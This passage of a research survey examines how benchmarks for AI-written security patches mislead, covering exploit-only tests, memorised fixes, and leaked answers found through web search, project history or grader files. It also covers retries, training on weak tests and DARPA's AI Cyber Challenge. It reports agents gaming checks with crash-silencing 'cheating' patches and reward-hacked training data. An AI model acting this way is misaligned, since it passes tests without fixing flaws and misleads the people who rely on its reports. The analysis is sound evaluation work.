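Le and colleagues write that the maintainer-test score improved "much more slowly" than the exploit-test score, but their numbers don't really support this. From the oldest model to the newest, the exploit-test score rose by 12.5 percentage points (14 bugs) and the maintainer-test score rose by 16.9 points (19 bugs). Their description fits the remaining failures better. These fell by more than half on the exploit test, from 25 to 11, and by less than a third on the maintainer test, from 63 to 44. The newest model wrote more patches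 that passed the maintainers' own tests than the oldest did, and a smaller share of its exploit-test passes were false.

The researchers ran each model only once, so a difference of a few bugs could be due to chance. Opus is also a larger class of model than Sonnet, so the last step in the table changes both the model's generation and its size.

PatchBench allows a similar comparison because Shen and colleagues ran older and newer models in OpenHands. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the original PoC rose only 1.9 points, from 96.2% to 98.1%, while the score on both checks rose from 42.3% to 58.2%. Judged by the exploit test alone, the newer model would have seemed barely better at repair. A weak test can hide progress as well as exaggerate ability, because the score has little room to rise once nearly every patch passes.

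Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), whose leaderboard is dated November 5, has results for some models newer than any in these studies. In its patching track, the agent gets the source code, the PoC and the sanitizer report. The grader reruns the PoC and compares the patched program's behaviour with that of the maintainers' fixed version on inputs the agent has not seen. This is much closer to PatchBench's method than to a plain exploit test.

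The leaderboard's headline score combines 56 patching tasks with 60 tasks in which the agent has to find an input that crashes a program, and it counts refusals as failures. GPT-6 Astra's 41.07% may therefore reflect which tasks the model was willing to attempt more than the quality of its patches. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.98% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.31%, a difference of about two tasks out of 116, and the combined score doesn't show whether those were patching tasks.

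### Errors in the stricter checks

Strict checks can also misclassify patches. The most common worry is that a test based on one particular fix will reject others that are just as good.

*I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (Gatti Pinheiro, 2026) describes CVE-Bench, a benchmark built from 20 recent flaws in Python projects. Many of the maintainers' fixes came without tests, so Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write security tests from each advisory and fix, and confirmed that they failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the repaired code. Five of these tests later turned out to reject valid fixes. Correcting them raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four extra successes in 60 runs. The ranking stayed the same, but some differences between models from OpenAI and Poolside became statistically significant.

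These tests were written by AI, so the error rate doesn't carry over to tests that maintainers write, though those can have the same problem. One of the PVBench tests, from the XML library libxml2, checks for a specific error message about a circular definition. A patch that detected the circular definition and safely rejected the file would still fail if it worded the message differently. Yu, Shi and colleagues reduced the risk by leaving out cases in which the maintainers' fix had also changed what the program does, but that doesn't prevent failures over details such as wording.

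PatchEval illustrates how much a benchmark's scores can change. In *PatchEval*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python, and the best system fixed 53 (23.0%). In July 2026 the project released PatchEval-Verified, with the same number of flaws and revised tests. According to its documentation, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), some of the original tests were tied too closely to one patch. On the new version, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 193 flaws (83.9%).

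Much of that rise must come from better models, but the models and the tests changed at the same time, so we can't tell how much comes from fairer tests. Some of the revised tests are strict enough that the original fix for the vulnerability may fail them, so the revision didn't simply make the tests easier. The revised tests focus on whether the flaw is still exploitable, so the closest comparison in PatchBench is the security check, where the same agent and model scored 81.7%. The match between the two scores may be a coincidence, because the benchmarks use different languages and different flaws.

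Grading software can fail a correct patch for reasons unrelated to the fix. Le and colleagues describe an agent that correctly fixed a flaw in Fiber, a web framework written in Go, and then extended one of the project's tests to cover it, as a careful developer would. The maintainers had edited the same test file. When the grader tried to insert their version, the edits conflicted and it recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before grading.

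Other errors make the checks too generous. The 1,702 patches that passed PVBench's maintainer tests include the 172 that relied on tricks such as allocating far too much memory. Adding those to the 1,250 failures raises the share of false passes from 42% to 48%. Of the patches that passed, 1,266 were equivalent to the maintainers' own fix, and most of the others worked but were slower or harder to follow.

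There is less evidence that these checks reject good patches than that they miss bad ones. Meta's experts didn't accept any patch that the state comparison had rejected, and all 18 of the Codex patches that failed only PatchBench's output comparison were faulty. Both samples are small, and each covers patches by a single model. Vals AI gives an example of a comparison that allowed for different approaches. For a flaw in the smart-card software OpenSC, three models passed with small local patches, although the maintainers had made a broader change in other files.

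The choice of bugs affects repair scores at least as much as the choice of checks. PatchBench leaves out every flaw that the developers fixed on the crash stack, although such flaws make up more than two thirds of SEC-bench. Patching near the crash is often right for those flaws but usually wrong on PatchBench, so PatchBench's false-pass rates are probably higher than for an ordinary mix of memory-safety bugs. The maintainer-test studies include only flaws whose fix came with a test, which biases them towards well-run projects.

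Exploit-test scores don't reflect the difference in difficulty between SEC-bench and PatchBench, a set that Shen and colleagues chose specifically to make patching at the crash site fail. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.3% on SEC-bench and 97.2% on PatchBench.

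## Memorised fixes, leaked answers and repeated attempts

Stricter tests catch wrong patches, but a score can mislead even when the patches are right. An agent may have remembered the developers' fix from its training data or found a copy in the test environment, and neither will help with a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Repeated attempts also inflate a score, because they give the agent more chances to pass the tests with a wrong patch.

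### Patches that resemble the historical fix

SEC-bench consists of old flaws in public projects. The developers' fixes are public too, so they may well be in a language model's training data. Shen and colleagues give an example from openexr, a library for image files, where Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. Its patch differed from theirs only in a comment, the wording of an error message and a small extra change to a loop.

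To find such patches automatically, they designed a similarity score called DiffBLEU. Let *D* be the developers' patch and *A* the agent's patch, and let *D′* and *A′* be the relevant code around each. Then:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 · BLEU(*D*, *A*) + 0.3 · WeightedBLEU(*D*, *A*) + 0.2 · Syntax(*D′*, *A′*) + 0.2 · DataFlow(*D′*, *A′*)

- BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many short runs of symbols in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch.
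- WeightedBLEU does the same but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords, such as "if" and "return".
- Syntax is the share of grammatical structures that match, such as an "if" statement with its condition.
- DataFlow is the share of matching links between the place where a variable gets its value and the places that use it.

Before comparing two patches, the software deletes comments and replaces literal values, such as the text of an error message, with placeholders. It also keeps added and deleted lines separate, because adding a check and removing one are opposite edits.

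A patch that scores above 0.75 counts as memorised. To choose that threshold, three security researchers labelled whether each of 100 patches written by the model Kimi K2.6 was similar to the developers' fix. In a second set of 100, every patch above the threshold was substantially similar to the developers' fix, as were 1.1% of those below it.

Shen and colleagues then compared three models with and without an agent harness on SEC-bench's 300 tasks. Without the harness, a model couldn't run anything and saw only the code that the developers had later changed, plus some definitions. With the harness, it had all the usual SEC-bench materials, including the PoC.

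| Model | Flagged without a harness | Flagged with a harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

They suggest that an agent gathers better context from the codebase, which could help the model recall the old fix.

### Other explanations for the resemblance

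DiffBLEU measures how alike two patches are, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show why they are alike, because the companies don't publish their training data. A high score doesn't prove that a patch is correct either.

Two programmers working independently may write the same one-line bounds check, and so may two models. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) offers some evidence of this from ordinary bug fixing. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem. When the prompt included part of the real fix and told the model to avoid it, 6 of the 141 passing patches still matched the real fix. When the prompt left it out, 28 of 91 did (31%). The model labelled one of the matching patches "minimal true fix". Rajan can't tell whether the model remembered these fixes or simply found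 the shortest code that passed.

An agent has more chances than a bare model to arrive at the developers' fix independently. It can compile its patch, run the PoC and discard whatever fails, so more of its final patches work, and working patches for a small flaw tend to look alike.

The agent could also have copied the fix. Le and colleagues found that SEC-bench supplies each project's full version history, including the later commit that fixed the flaw. Unlike a bare model, an agent with a command line can search that history, which might account for part of the jump from 11% to 25%. Shen and colleagues don't report whether their agents searched it.

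PatchBench moves each flaw into newer code and rewrites the code around it. On its tasks, DiffBLEU flagged between 0% and 1.4% of the same three agents' patches. About 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed entirely different places from the reference patch. The alterations clearly stopped agents from submitting the old fix, but they don't show why the SEC-bench patches had matched. PatchBench tasks also lack an obvious fix at the crash site, so fewer patches would match by coincidence.

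Codex passed about 292 of the 300 SEC-bench tasks, and DiffBLEU flagged about 66 of its patches as possibly memorised. If all 66 had failed, the score would have been about 75% instead of 97.3%. The score without memorised fixes could be lower still, because a model may remember a fix but write it differently enough to score below 0.75 on DiffBLEU.

Le and colleagues argue that memorisation may raise the scores on their 112 bugs but doesn't explain the test failures. A model that mostly reproduced the developers' fixes should also pass the developers' tests, yet a third or more of the patches that blocked the PoC failed them.

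### Answers in the test environment

Leaks are easier to demonstrate than memorisation, because the log records the agent reading the answer. Le and colleagues describe three leaks, all with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the first case, web search was on, which is Claude Code's default. The task was to fix a flaw in xz, a compression package for Go, that let an attacker make the program read endless input. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests, the last of which fetched the developers' fix. Eleven turns later, it submitted its own version of the fix and cited the page.

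For a flaw in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages, the researchers deliberately left the project's history in place. According to the bug description, an earlier issue, number 56, had come back. The agent searched the history for that number, found a commit containing the change it needed, and followed it almost line for line. A human developer would probably have done the same, and it would be good practice outside a benchmark.

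The third leak came from a mistake in an early version of the researchers' own harness, which they later recreated. The agent had full permissions and was told to look for build commands in a folder that also held the grader's files, including the developers' patch. The agent opened a configuration file that gave the patch's location, and its edits were identical to the developers' text.

Maintainer tests can't detect any of this, because a copied fix still repairs the vulnerability. The xz and bluemonday patches both passed the exploit test and the maintainer test. Each score wrongly counts something the agent looked up as something it worked out.

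Blocking one way to get the fix often leaves another open. If a researcher switches off the web search tool, an agent with a command line can still download the fix. If the researcher also cuts the network connection, the fix may still be in the project's history. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that none blocks network access at the system level and six keep the full history.

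Agents that can reach leaked answers may not do so often. Readable answer files affected only about 5% of cases in a full run, and Le and colleagues don't give separate figures for web search and project history.

### Build instructions and readable PoCs

Some differences between test set-ups change the score but aren't leaks. For example, some benchmarks give the agent build instructions, as a developer using an AI tool normally can, while others require the agent to work out how to build the project.

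Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on their 112 bugs with and without the commands for building and testing each project. The agent didn't have the PoC in either case.

| Language | PoC blocked, without commands | PoC blocked, with commands | Maintainer test, without | Maintainer test, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ (25 bugs) | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Go (62 bugs) | 72.6% | 69.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
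| Rust (25 bugs) | 80.0% | 84.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |

The commands raised the exploit-test score by 20 percentage points in C and C++ but made little difference in other languages. A plausible explanation is that C and C++ projects use many different build systems, while nearly all Go and Rust projects use the same standard commands, which an agent can use without being given them. The 20-point gain represents only five bugs in a single run, so its exact size is uncertain. On the maintainer test, the gain was two bugs.

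Another experiment tested whether showing the agent the PoC helps. For the Go bugs, the PoC was a short program that called the vulnerable function. Showing it raised the exploit-test score from 69.4% to 95.2%, or 16 more bugs, but only four more bugs passed the maintainer test. Most of the extra exploit-test passes were therefore false passes, or at least patches that the maintainers' test would reject.

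For C and C++, the PoC was usually a file of unreadable data, and showing it to the agent changed neither score. Le and colleagues conclude that a readable PoC helps because it shows which function the attack uses and what the caller expects. That may be right, but the C and C++ result is weak evidence for it, because the agent already blocked the PoC for 23 of those 25 bugs without seeing it and had almost no room to improve. The Go agent may also have improved simply because having the PoC let it run the grader's own check before submitting.

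### Failures with nothing to do with the patch

Harness faults can lower a score too. Le and colleagues noticed that some Claude Code runs took far longer than the commands in them should have. They couldn't find the cause in the logs of the agent's work. They eventually found that Claude Code sent each command to a second, smaller model for a safety check before running it. Their system had no connection to that model, so each request timed out after about two minutes, and the command then ran.

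At that rate, 15 commands would use up the researchers' usual 30-minute limit. Large projects suffered most, because an agent needs more commands to explore and test them. Anyone who saw only the results would have concluded that the model was bad at large projects.

In the Fiber example, too, clashing test files caused a correct fix to be recorded as a failure. Permissions can be too tight as well as too loose, for example if they prevent the agent from installing software the project needs to compile.

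Leaks and false failures affect different agents, so they don't cancel out. Leaks raise the scores of agents that search widely. Timeouts lower the scores of agents that run many commands, and file clashes lower the scores of those that write their own tests. Two equally capable systems could therefore get quite different scores.

### Stopping at the first pass

Most repair systems keep trying until a patch passes. Suppose each attempt by such a system has a 5% chance of producing a real fix, a 20% chance of a false pass and a 75% chance of failing the exploit test. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

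The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so the system reports a fix 94% of the time. Each pass has a 5 in 25 chance of being real, so the system reports a real fix about 19% of the time (0.94 × 0.2).

| Attempts allowed | Reported as fixed | Real fixes | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 58% | 12% | 46% |
| 5 | 76% | 15% | 61% |
| 10 | 94% | 19% | 75% |

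Retries raise the rate of real fixes in this example from 5% to 19%, but they also widen the gap between the score and that rate from 20 percentage points to about 75. If the system could recognise a real fix and kept going until it found one, ten attempts would produce a real fix 1 − 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 40%. With the weak test, the search ends too soon in about half of the cases that ten attempts could have solved.

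The example assumes that every attempt has the same odds, which is probably too generous. Easy flaws tend to get a real fix early, so later attempts go mostly to hard flaws, for which the system may be able to produce only false passes.

Repeated attempts can also make superficial fixes more likely. Meta's patch generator ran in sequences of up to five steps, and the model received the error message from each failed patch before writing the next. If a sequence failed, the generator started over without that history, up to ten times. Meta observed that "cheating", meaning patches that removed the crash without fixing its cause, happened more often when the model retried within one sequence. It didn't publish counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

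Meta doesn't explain the pattern, but the feedback may be partly responsible. After a failed patch, the model received only a message that the program didn't compile or still crashed, and each further message of that kind focuses it on the crash. Meta suggests allowing the model to answer "I cannot fix it", which might reduce the cheating but also lower the success rate.

Of the 73 patches that Meta's generator produced with Llama 4 Maverick, 60% passed on the first attempt. The rest needed more attempts, and the number of passes was still rising at the tenth attempt. Meta took this as a sign that more retries could improve results. But only five of the 73 patches survived both fuzzing and expert review, and Meta doesn't say which attempts produced them. If all five came early, the later attempts produced only false passes.

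More persistence can still produce real fixes. In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 study a weaker model's failed repairs and write better instructions and tools for it. One new rule for the small model Gemma-4-E4B was never to finish until the exploit test passed. The model then ran the exploit 9.4 times per flaw instead of 5.1. Its score rose from 4.8% to 40.8% on SEC-bench and from zero to 10.4% on PatchBench. The model also got new tools for reading and editing code, so the rule doesn't account for the whole gain.

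### Training on the exploit test

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score comes from the exploit test, a patch that passes without fixing the vulnerability earns the same reward as a real fix.

In the example above, a quarter of all attempts earn the reward, and four in five of those are false passes. If training makes both kinds of pass more likely in the same proportion until every attempt passes, 20% of the model's attempts will be real fixes and 80% will be false passes. Its rate of real fixes will have risen from 5% to 20%, but its score will have risen from 25% to 100%. The share of real fixes could be even lower, because a null check at the crash site stops many different PoCs, and a model may learn to add one more easily than it learns to trace each error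 to its cause.

Lbath and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized open model, on 153 flaws from projects that aren't in their evaluation benchmarks. The model earned a reward when the program compiled and the PoC no longer triggered the flaw. They compared the trained model with their own method, which leaves the model unchanged and improves the instructions and tools around it.

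| Gemma-4-31B | SEC-bench | PatchBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5% | 5.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 17.0% |
| Improved instructions and tools | 77.7% | 18.5% |

Reinforcement learning on a weak test still tripled the model's PatchBench score, from about three of 53 tasks to nine. Some of the gain came from submitting patches more often. Before training, the model hit a time or step limit without submitting a patch in 45% of its SEC-bench runs, mostly because it kept repeating the same command. Training cut this share to 35%.

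The experiment doesn't show whether false passes became more common, because Lbath and colleagues don't report how many patches blocked the PoC but failed stricter checks, either before or after training. They also trained the model for longer, until it matched the 77.7% on SEC-bench, but give no PatchBench score for that version, where a growing gap between the two benchmarks would be most likely to appear.

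The last two rows of the table give some reason to suspect one. The improved instructions and tools beat reinforcement learning by 20 points on SEC-bench but by only 1.5 on PatchBench, a difference of less than one task. PatchBench is harder and the sample is small, so this may mean little. Lbath and colleagues had also tried to prevent false passes in their own method with a stricter check during training that tested variants of the PoC as well as the original.

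No published experiment appears to have trained the same repair model twice, once on the exploit test and once on a stricter check, and compared the false passes. The claim that exploit-test training teaches models to write symptom patches therefore still rests mainly on reasoning about how reinforcement learning works.

There is better evidence that wrong patches get into training data. Rajan examined the 5,016 attempts that other researchers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model for fixing ordinary bugs. Those researchers had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the correct fixes, and 19.4% gave a different result from the correct fix on a case that the bug report described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as results in a different order. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong, but no human checked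 their judgments.

One of the wrong fixes removed a login service's requirement for an encrypted connection, so a model trained on it was learning to introduce a security flaw. The 6.9% figure is far below the 42% of passing patches that failed the maintainer tests in PVBench. But it can't serve as an estimate for security repair, because the tasks were ordinary bugs, many of them planted by the researchers, and the tests checked for correct results instead of just a crash.

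A small share of wrong rewards may not do much harm. Rajan cites an experiment by Chuyifei Zhang, who trained a model on short Python exercises with and without leaky tests. Results on new exercises differed by 0.20 percentage points. This is only mildly reassuring, because short exercises leave less room for a plausible wrong answer than a large C program does.

At least one developer already tries to filter out undeserved rewards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing later project history from coding tasks, grading each patch in a separate environment, and using another model to inspect the patches that pass. If that model judges a patch to be a hack, the patch earns no reward. The report doesn't measure how many hacks this inspection misses.

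Much of the research on training models for security repair avoids the exploit test. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* explains that tests for security flaws are often weak or missing, so several systems reward a patch for resembling the human fix, and others have a trained model judge it. The *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes a reward that is computed without running code and is meant to credit patches that have the same meaning in different words. A model can't earn these rewards just by silencing a crash, but rewarding resemblance to the human fix encourages the similarity that DiffBLEU flags.

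## The AI Cyber Challenge: what expert review found in patches that passed

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) avoided some of these problems by using new flaws and grading patches partly on inputs the competing systems had never seen. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built systems that had to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. The August 2024 semifinal cut the field from 42 teams to seven.

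The most detailed account of the final is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). The group includes members of three finalist teams and of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition.

### Planted flaws in real projects

The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. It had 48 scored challenges based on 24 real projects, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. In 16 challenges, the systems searched a whole codebase. In the other 32, they looked for flaws that a proposed code change had introduced or exposed.

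The challenges contained 63 flaws known to the organisers. They had written most of these by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities, so that no language model could have seen the fixes in training. Some were rather artificial. Zhang and colleagues mention three backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking contests. A system could fix these by deleting them. Ordinary flaws are harder to fix because they are usually in code that does something useful.

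### Replaying every team's inputs

The competition called a PoC a "proof of vulnerability". A valid PoC earned up to 2 points and a correct patch earned up to 6. Both values fell by half as the deadline approached. Teams could also earn points by judging bug reports and matching patches to the right PoCs.

According to DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025), the organisers judged a patch by applying it, building the program and running the available functional tests. After the deadline, they also replayed their own PoCs and every PoC that any team had submitted for the same flaw, and the patch had to stop them all.

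In the guide's example, three teams submit four PoCs for one flaw, and the organisers add a fifth. If team A's patch stops team A's own PoC but fails to stop one of team B's, it earns nothing. The semifinal had tested each patch against a single PoC, so the final switched to testing with variant exploits.

The systems didn't see their rivals' PoCs, and the replay happened only after the deadline, so a system couldn't keep rewriting a patch until it passed, as an agent can on SEC-bench. The rules also banned patches that evade the sanitizer or hide a flaw unrealistically, such as one that stops a program from freeing the same memory twice by deleting every call that frees memory.

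The replay tested patches only against PoCs that people had found. In the guide's example, another flaw has just one PoC, from team C, so the replay would test team C's patch only against an input the team already had.

### Penalties for wrong patches

A team's points on each challenge were multiplied by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of the team's counted submissions that were accurate. A team that was right nine times out of ten lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. The first version of the rules, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), had used a square instead of a fourth power, which would have cost a team 25% for being right half the time.

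Duplicate patches and patches that fixed nothing counted as inaccurate. Patches that built but failed the functional tests did not, because developers routinely revise such patches.

Even the softer penalty made several teams cautious. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a finalist's summary of interviews with all seven teams, describes three teams that never submitted a patch without a PoC. One of them, Team Atlanta, had disabled its system's ability to submit such patches. Theori took more risks and allowed up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a PoC.

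Avoiding the penalty for duplicates also took effort that had little to do with repair. lkmidas (2025), in *Two-year Recap*, says the team 42-b3yond-6ug added two components for this purpose shortly before the deadline. The system tested each patch on the PoCs for other bugs. If two patches each stopped the other's PoCs, it submitted only one of them.

Rivalry may have made the tests stricter. *AIxCC curl details* (2025) notes that teams could try to lower rivals' scores by finding flaws in their patches. Trail of Bits reports that it chose some of its PoCs with this in mind.

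Only 32% of Theori's 63 counted patches were correct, and its strategy lost it 16.3 points in penalties. Without any penalties, it would have finished second instead of third.

### DARPA's totals and costs

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Percentages differ between sources because DARPA later corrected the total number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. The earlier figure comes from the award slides by the programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

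| Denominator | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| 70 planted flaws (first count) | 77% | 61% |
| 63 planted flaws (corrected count) | 86% | 68% |
| 54 flaws found | – | 80% |

The systems patched 68% of the 63 vulnerabilities and 80% of those they identified. DARPA's announcement wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities "identified".

These totals also combine the results of seven systems, so a flaw counts as patched if any of them fixed it. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. The winner, Team Atlanta, produced about 31 correct patches, judging by Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures. So no single system fixed more than about half as many flaws as the organisers had planted.

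Some of the shortfall was unrelated to repair. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to how reliably the systems ran. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped making progress partway through, possibly because a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, of which the systems had patched 12. According to the Open Source Security Foundation, testers eventually confirmed 27 issues.

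DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per "competition task". Carney's slides define this as the cost of any success, including a PoC or a correct judgement of a bug report, so it is not the price of a patch. The figure is hard to reproduce. The teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,400 successes at $152 each, but Zhang and colleagues' tables imply only a little over 400 correct submissions of all kinds, excluding duplicates. The average may include duplicates or leave out some of the spending.

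About 99 of those correct submissions were patches. The full $359,000 works out to roughly $3,600 per correct patch, including the cost of finding the flaws and of searching code that had none. That is still within the range of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that DARPA cites for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws.

The competition is therefore good evidence that automated systems can find and repair flaws in large, real codebases at a modest cost. The evidence is stronger than a PoC-only score because the fixes weren't public and each patch had to stop every PoC the teams and organisers had for the flaw, including any unavailable to the system that wrote the patch. The competition alone doesn't support DARPA's broader statement that the technology will give defenders an edge.

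### Expert review of passing patches

Zhang and colleagues ran two agents outside the competition to learn which of the 63 flaws a fairly simple agent could fix. One was Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The other was MultiRetrieval, a basic component of Team Atlanta's system that searches the code and writes a patch. Both agents got the organisers' PoCs and the sanitizer reports, so they didn't have to find the flaws. Each had three runs per flaw and up to three patches per run.

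Two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed the exploit test and the functional tests.

| Agent | Passed every automatic check | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (37.7%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (45.6%) |

MultiRetrieval did better on the automatic checks, but Claude Code fixed more flaws. The totals combine the three runs, so a flaw apparently counts as fixed if any run fixed it. The error rate for a single run could well be higher.

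Model fees for the Claude Code experiment came to $119.53, or less than $4 per correct fix. The expert review took one person a week, which would normally cost far more. On these figures, identifying such an agent's wrong patches costs more than generating the patches.

Many of the errors followed the patterns described earlier. In pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, certain inputs made the program loop forever, and agents capped the number of iterations without fixing the cause. In mongoose, a networking library, the sanitizer report listed the original source files but not the single merged file that the compiler used, so agents missed it.

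Other patches changed what the program did. One for libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because each pixel's colour depends partly on its neighbours. Another, for a library that unpacks archives, rewrote the links inside an archive when it should only have checked that they were safe. Some patches added new bugs. One for systemd, which manages services on Linux, removed a call that frees memory, so the program leaked memory.

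A few errors occurred because the agents didn't know the project well enough. Network packets include their own length, which an attacker can falsify. In Wireshark, agents confused this length with the one the program had verified.

### Why some competition systems made fewer errors

Team Atlanta got 83.8% of its counted patches right, Trail of Bits got 79.2% right, and Shellphish got all 11 right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the more accurate systems still got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong but did much better than the two simple agents.

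The comparison is approximate. The teams' rates appear to come from the competition's scoring records, not from the review of the simple agents' patches. The teams also chose which patches to submit, while the simple agents tried every flaw. The researchers have some stake in the result, since a high error rate for the simple agents makes the competition systems look better. But one of the simple agents was part of Team Atlanta's own system, and they report its failures in full.

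The more accurate systems checked their patches more thoroughly before submitting them. Team Atlanta tested each patch on every PoC it had found and asked a language model whether the patch addressed the root cause. Trail of Bits tested its patches on up to 15 PoCs per sanitizer and used a separate agent to analyse failed attempts. Shellphish tested its patches on up to 20 PoCs per flaw and then fuzzed the patched program for five minutes.

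Theori also tested its patches on every PoC it had, yet most of the patches were wrong. Its errors came mainly in bursts on one or two challenges, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its submission strategy. A system can't test a speculative patch this way because it has no PoC to replay. Nobody has removed these checks one at a time to measure their effects, so the evidence linking checking to accuracy comes from a comparison of seven very different systems.

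The competition systems fixed 16 flaws that both simple agents had failed to fix, including some of those in mongoose and systemd. But even with thorough checking, the systems from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits both failed more than half the time on PatchBench's harder tasks.

### The same flaws with newer models

For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of Team Atlanta, which won the challenge, gave the 63 flaws to newer agents. They tested ten combinations of four agent programs and five models, all in their February 2026 versions. Each agent got the PoC and crash log and had up to three attempts, with error messages after each failure. The team read all 630 resulting patches, and a second reviewer checked 456 of them.

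The best combinations fixed about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. About 80% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were correct, up from 62%. The weakest combination fixed about 36 flaws, and about 60% of its passing patches were correct.

Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so a difference of two or three flaws between combinations may be chance. The gain of 12 over the 2025 result is less likely to be chance, and it may be an underestimate, because the 2025 result of 33 combines the best of three runs.

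The reviewers were not fully independent. They graded other companies' agents on flaws from a contest their own team had won, and they promote their open-source repair software in the same post. They also don't say whether they knew which agent had written each patch. None of this gives them an obvious reason to favour one agent over another, but an outside review would be more convincing.

They sorted the 145 wrong patches by type. Some patches had more than one fault, so the counts add up to more than 145.

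| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom instead of the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of defence | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

The most common fault was broken behaviour, as it was among AgenticRepair's false passes. For example, several agents correctly added a null check but made the function return early, which skipped work it still had to do.

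The patches labelled "wrong kind of defence" include some for a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library. The flaw was a variant of one that lets an attacker make the program look up data from a remote server. Many agents restricted the lookups to approved protocols, but the correct fix was to disable them entirely.

The 145 wrong patches were for 34 of the 63 flaws, and none of the ten combinations produced a false pass on the other 29. Yu, Shi and colleagues had seen similar clustering in PVBench, where it suggested that agreement between agents is weak evidence that a patch is right.

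Comparing patches may be more useful. Team Atlanta gave another agent several patches for the same flaw, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and asked it to choose the best. Its choices generally matched or beat the best single agent's patches, though adding more than three candidates helped little. The team suggests that a root-cause fix stands out next to a patch that only suppresses the crash. The method cannot produce a correct fix if every candidate is wrong.

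## When a study understates AI repair: the dispute over 1Password's results

Most of the scoring problems so far make AI repair look better than it is, but a study can also make it look worse. CVE-Bench had five tests that rejected good fixes, and a timeout in Claude Code could have made a model seem bad at large projects. In August 2026, 1Password, which makes a password manager, reported that only 26% of the AI-written patches in its study were clean fixes. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits called 1Password's benchmark misleading and gave its own figure of 86%.

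### Six flaws and 6,480 patches

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws. (The acronym is their name for patches that look like fixes but contain defects.) The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

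The researchers also chose only complex flaws, whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. *CVE-Bench*, by contrast, left out fixes that needed major changes to a project's programming interface, so its tasks lean towards compact patches. Neither set represents the ordinary mix of flaws that developers have to fix.

For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts and used them in three working modes. A model had to write its patch in one go, revise it with the help of a validator, or explore the code freely. With 20 attempts at each combination, the total was:

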